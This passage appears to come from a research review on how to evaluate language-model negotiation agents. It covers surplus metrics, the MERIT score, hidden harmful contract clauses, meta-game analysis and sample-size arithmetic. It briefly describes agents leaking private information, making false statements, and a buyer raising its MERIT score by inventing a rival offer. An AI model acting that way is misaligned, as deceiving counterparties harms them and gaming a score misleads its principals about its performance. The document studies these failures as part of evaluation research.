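| Correct refusals | Share of negotiations with no bargaining range that end without a deal |
| Leaked secrets | Share of negotiations in which the agent reveals a fact it was supposed to keep private |
| False statements | Number of claims that contradict the facts in the agent's instructions |
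| Fidelity to the principal | How closely the agent's choices match its principal's instructions and preferences |

Deal rate is not on this list because a deal can be good or bad for the principal. Suppose one buyer's agent reaches a deal in nine of ten negotiations, with a surplus of $5 each, and another reaches a deal in seven of ten, with a surplus of $20 each. Despite its higher deal rate, the first agent averages a surplus of $4.50 per negotiation, compared with $14 for the second. Deal rate still helps explain a low surplus, since it shows whether the agent lost deals or agreed to poor terms.

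Software can block deals that breach a limit, so researchers should count breaches before the software removes them. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, which often accepted loss-making contracts. But an agent that relies on these checks may waste time negotiating deals that the software will reject.

Leaks are difficult to measure because an opponent can infer an agent's limit from its offers alone. The revised *AgenticPay* prompts each agent to estimate the other side's reservation price in writing before every message. Liu and colleagues use these estimates to help agents plan, but a researcher could also use them to measure leaks. If a seller estimates the buyer's limit much more accurately when it sees the buyer's messages than when it sees only the offers, the messages probably reveal that limit.

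*Used Car Salesbots?* studies both honesty and credulity in agents that bargain by text, since an honest agent can still do badly if it believes everything it hears. It compares cases where neither side, one side or both sides have private information. Testing credulity requires an opponent that sometimes lies, because trusting a truthful opponent is not a mistake.

Fidelity to the user's preferences is the hardest measure to simulate. A researcher could give the agent a preference that costs money to honour, such as avoiding aggressive tactics with a colleague, and check whether it does so. For personal taste, real people would need to rank the outcomes, as in Anthropic's book trial. A fuller evaluation would also report behaviour alongside the deals, such as the lying, reputation and arithmetic that *PieArena* records.

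### Testing a score against human preferences

Combining measures into one score requires deciding how much each one matters. Oh and colleagues based this decision on people's choices between pairs of negotiations. Their score for buyers, called MERIT, combines three components:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × bargaining power + 1.10 × match.

Surplus is the buyer's share of the bargaining range. Bargaining power is the drop in price from the seller's opening offer, divided by the gap between that offer and the seller's cost. Match is how similar the purchased item's description is to that of the item the buyer wanted, measured by using a language model to turn both descriptions into lists of numbers and comparing the lists.

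For the bicycle that a seller listed at $120 and sold for $75, the surplus component is 25/40 = 0.625 and bargaining power is 45/60 = 0.75. If it is the right bicycle, match is 1 and the total is about 2.40 out of 3. If the seller had opened at $200 and still sold the same bicycle for $75, the total would be about 2.53. A buyer can therefore score higher just because the seller's opening price was unrealistic.

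Oh and colleagues recruited 180 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them which of two negotiations was better. MERIT matched their choices better than profit alone, scoring 0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these people had only read the negotiations and didn't have to keep what was bought. MERIT's match component would also give the highest score to the agent in Anthropic's trial that bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to one they already had.

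An earlier paper, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), reports the same weights and two accuracy figures. It introduces AgoraBench's forerunner, BargainArena, which has six types of market and nine kinds of consumer goods. It mentions 20 participants, while the later paper mentions 180 in total. Since 180 is 20 for each of nine products, both papers probably describe the same survey, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

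AgoraBench also shows why deal rate can mislead. In one setup, a program set the buyer's offers, raising them steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget, and the model handled only the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 67.1% of single-product negotiations in this setup, with an average MERIT score of 1.86. When it chose its own prices, it closed nearly all of them but scored only 1.46. The lower deal rate was worth accepting if the buyer could easily try another seller, but perhaps not if the buyer urgently needed the product.

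MERIT measures only how well the buyer does and has no penalty for lying. A buyer who gets a lower price by inventing a rival offer scores higher than an honest buyer who pays more. A fuller evaluation would therefore need to measure false statements separately, even when a score matches people's choices fairly well.

### Harmful clauses in a contract

A contract can be harmful even if its price is within the agent's limit. For example, a laptop contract might let the seller charge $50 a month for maintenance until the buyer cancels in writing. A benchmark that scores only price, delivery and returns would give this contract the same score as an otherwise identical one without the charge.

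Liu and colleagues ran a small test of this problem in the revised *AgenticPay*, with abusive clauses hidden in contract text. They report that the models showed "baseline robustness to obvious contract exploitation", but they don't give counts, and they list the test's limited scope among the benchmark's limitations. The test is therefore weak evidence about how models handle subtle clauses, or an opponent that rewrites a clause after an agent rejects it.

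A fuller evaluation should include enough trials to detect rare failures. If an agent rejects the harmful clause in all of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (95% confidence bound). After 300 trials without a failure, the bound falls to about 1%. The evaluation should also include unusual but harmless clauses, because an agent could otherwise pass by rejecting every contract with unfamiliar wording.

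### Why the opponent matters

An agent's score can depend as much on its opponent as on its own ability. Suppose two types of agent bargain over the $40 surplus from the bicycle. Firm agents demand $30, so two of them never agree. Flexible agents split the surplus evenly with each other but accept $10 from a Firm agent.

| Agent | Gain against Firm | Gain against Flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | $0 | $30 |
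| Flexible | $10 | $20 |

In self-play, Flexible earns $20 and Firm earns nothing. But if everyone else uses Flexible, a principal can earn $30 by switching to Firm. As more principals switch, Firm agents meet each other more often and lose more deals. When half of all agents are Firm, both types earn $15 on average, so nobody gains by switching, and a quarter of negotiations fail.

This kind of reasoning is called meta-game analysis, because it treats the choice of agent as a game. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied it in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* to nine language-model variants, a trained agent and some simple programs, which divided items they valued differently. They estimated what each agent earned against each of the others and looked for equilibrium mixes of agents. They also measured regret, which is how much a principal could gain by switching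 agents. In the bicycle example, regret is $10 if everybody uses Flexible.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of total gains and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid program called Tough. These models are now old, but the result shows that testing against even a simple opponent can reveal a weakness that self-play might miss.

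Meta-game analysis also prevents weak opponents from distorting a ranking. If a tournament includes several agents that give in to any demand, Firm will get a high average even if no sensible principal would use those agents. An equilibrium gives such agents no weight. In real markets, however, people may keep using a weak agent because they don't notice its poor results, as happened in Anthropic's office trial. Researchers should therefore also report results against the mix of agents that people actually use.

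Self-play also can't show which side is responsible for an uneven split. In the supply-chain game of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Qwen3-Max got 91% of the surplus as a buyer against a copy of itself. It could have been an excellent buyer or a poor seller. When it sold to other providers' flagship models, it kept 27% of the surplus, less than either of those models kept as a seller. Poor selling was therefore at least part of the reason for the uneven split.

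Self-play can also overstate deal rates. In BargainArena, Oh and colleagues found that most models made more deals with models from the same family. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, reports that more capable agents increase the total gains but take more from weaker ones. A test that pairs each model only with itself would record the larger gains but miss how much stronger agents take from weaker ones.

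Researchers were testing negotiating programs against varied opponents long before they tested language models. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010, programs from different teams bargain with each other over several issues at once. Each program has private preferences and has to infer the other side's from its offers. In 2019, the organisers gave agents a partial ranking of outcomes instead of the exact preferences of the people they represented, which made the competition more like bargaining for a real person.

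Agents in the competition's main league exchange structured offers instead of free text, so the league can't test persuasion or lying. But its agents would make good opponents for language models in the conditions without conversation, because they bargain in different ways, cost almost nothing to run and don't share the tendencies of any particular language model.

### How many negotiations are enough

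Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and a researcher wants to detect a difference of 5 points between two conditions. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of negotiations per condition:

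n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/5)² = 392.

The first version of *AgenticPay* ran each of its 111 tasks once per model. Assuming the same standard deviation and independent tasks, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 9.4 points. The top model led the second by 4.7 points, and the second led the third by 0.5. Detecting a 0.5-point difference would take about 39,200 negotiations per model. The actual standard deviation may have been smaller, since the three leading models closed every deal, but even with a standard deviation of 15, the smallest detectable difference would be 5.6 points, which is larger than either gap.

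Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their scores task by task reduces the number of tasks needed. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, 196 shared tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference. Repeating a few tasks many times is less useful because it gives little evidence of how the models would do on other products. The revised *AgenticPay* ran all 160 tasks three times per model, and the averages varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.9 to 2.0 points. This variation reflects randomness in the agents' behaviour, but does not show how much scores would change with a different set of tasks.

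Every negotiation in the 16-condition design helps to measure all four features, which reduces the number needed. With 49 negotiations per condition, each feature is present in 392 negotiations and absent from 392, which is enough to detect an average effect of 5 points. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many negotiations, or 196 per condition.

Testing twelve models with 49 negotiations each in all 16 conditions would take 9,408 negotiations, slightly fewer than Liang and Xu ran. But the rankings within each condition would be unreliable, because 49 negotiations per model are only enough to detect differences of about 14 points or more. A researcher could instead run 392 negotiations per model in both the simplest and the fullest conditions, and 49 in each of the other 14. This would take 17,640 negotiations and make the two most important rankings much more precise.

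### What realism costs

A program has to work out what the agents agreed to before it can score a conversation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and extracted the quantity and payment. As a check, Liang and Xu had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do the same for 300 of them. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal, and on the quantity in all 276 deals. They disagreed on one payment, because an agent had written a price per unit instead of the total.

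A search of all the conversations found four errors of this type, and correcting them changed the overall split by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a single error can be serious. If a buyer orders 60 units at $45 each and the software records a total payment of $45 instead of $2,700, a normal contract looks like a huge gain for the buyer and a huge loss for the seller. Binding offers in a fixed format, like those in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, avoid most of these errors.

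Richer tests also require more decisions about scoring. Another researcher could reasonably choose different weights for *AgenticPay*'s GlobalScore, so Liu and colleagues also scored each deal by multiplying the two sides' shares of the maximum joint surplus. The highest possible score on this measure is 0.25, when the two sides split the full surplus evenly. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GlobalScore (35.6 against 34.8) but lower on the second measure (0.060 against 0.064). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first on both.

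The choice of measure also affects how harmful competition appears. Gemini's GlobalScore was 14% lower in markets with several buyers or sellers than in two-party tasks, while its average joint surplus was 10% lower. Gemini did worse in these markets on every measure Liu and colleagues tried, so the decline is more certain than its size.

Researchers also usually have to invent what each term is worth. *AgenticPay*'s products come from real sources such as Amazon, Airbnb and New York taxi records, but these don't show how much a particular buyer would pay for free returns. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescoring the same contracts with other values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook Gemini when each improvement in a term was worth less than the one before, but the closed models stayed ahead of the two open ones throughout. However, the agents had bargained according to the original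 values, so rescoring can't show what they would have agreed to if given the new ones.

Small changes to the prompt can affect scores too. On a subset of 32 tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored 24.5 with the standard instructions and 20.3 when it wasn't told to write down its view of the opponent before each message. That difference is much larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full benchmark. A researcher should keep the prompts as similar as possible across the 16 conditions, because otherwise the effect of better instructions could be mistaken for the effect of conversation or rivals.
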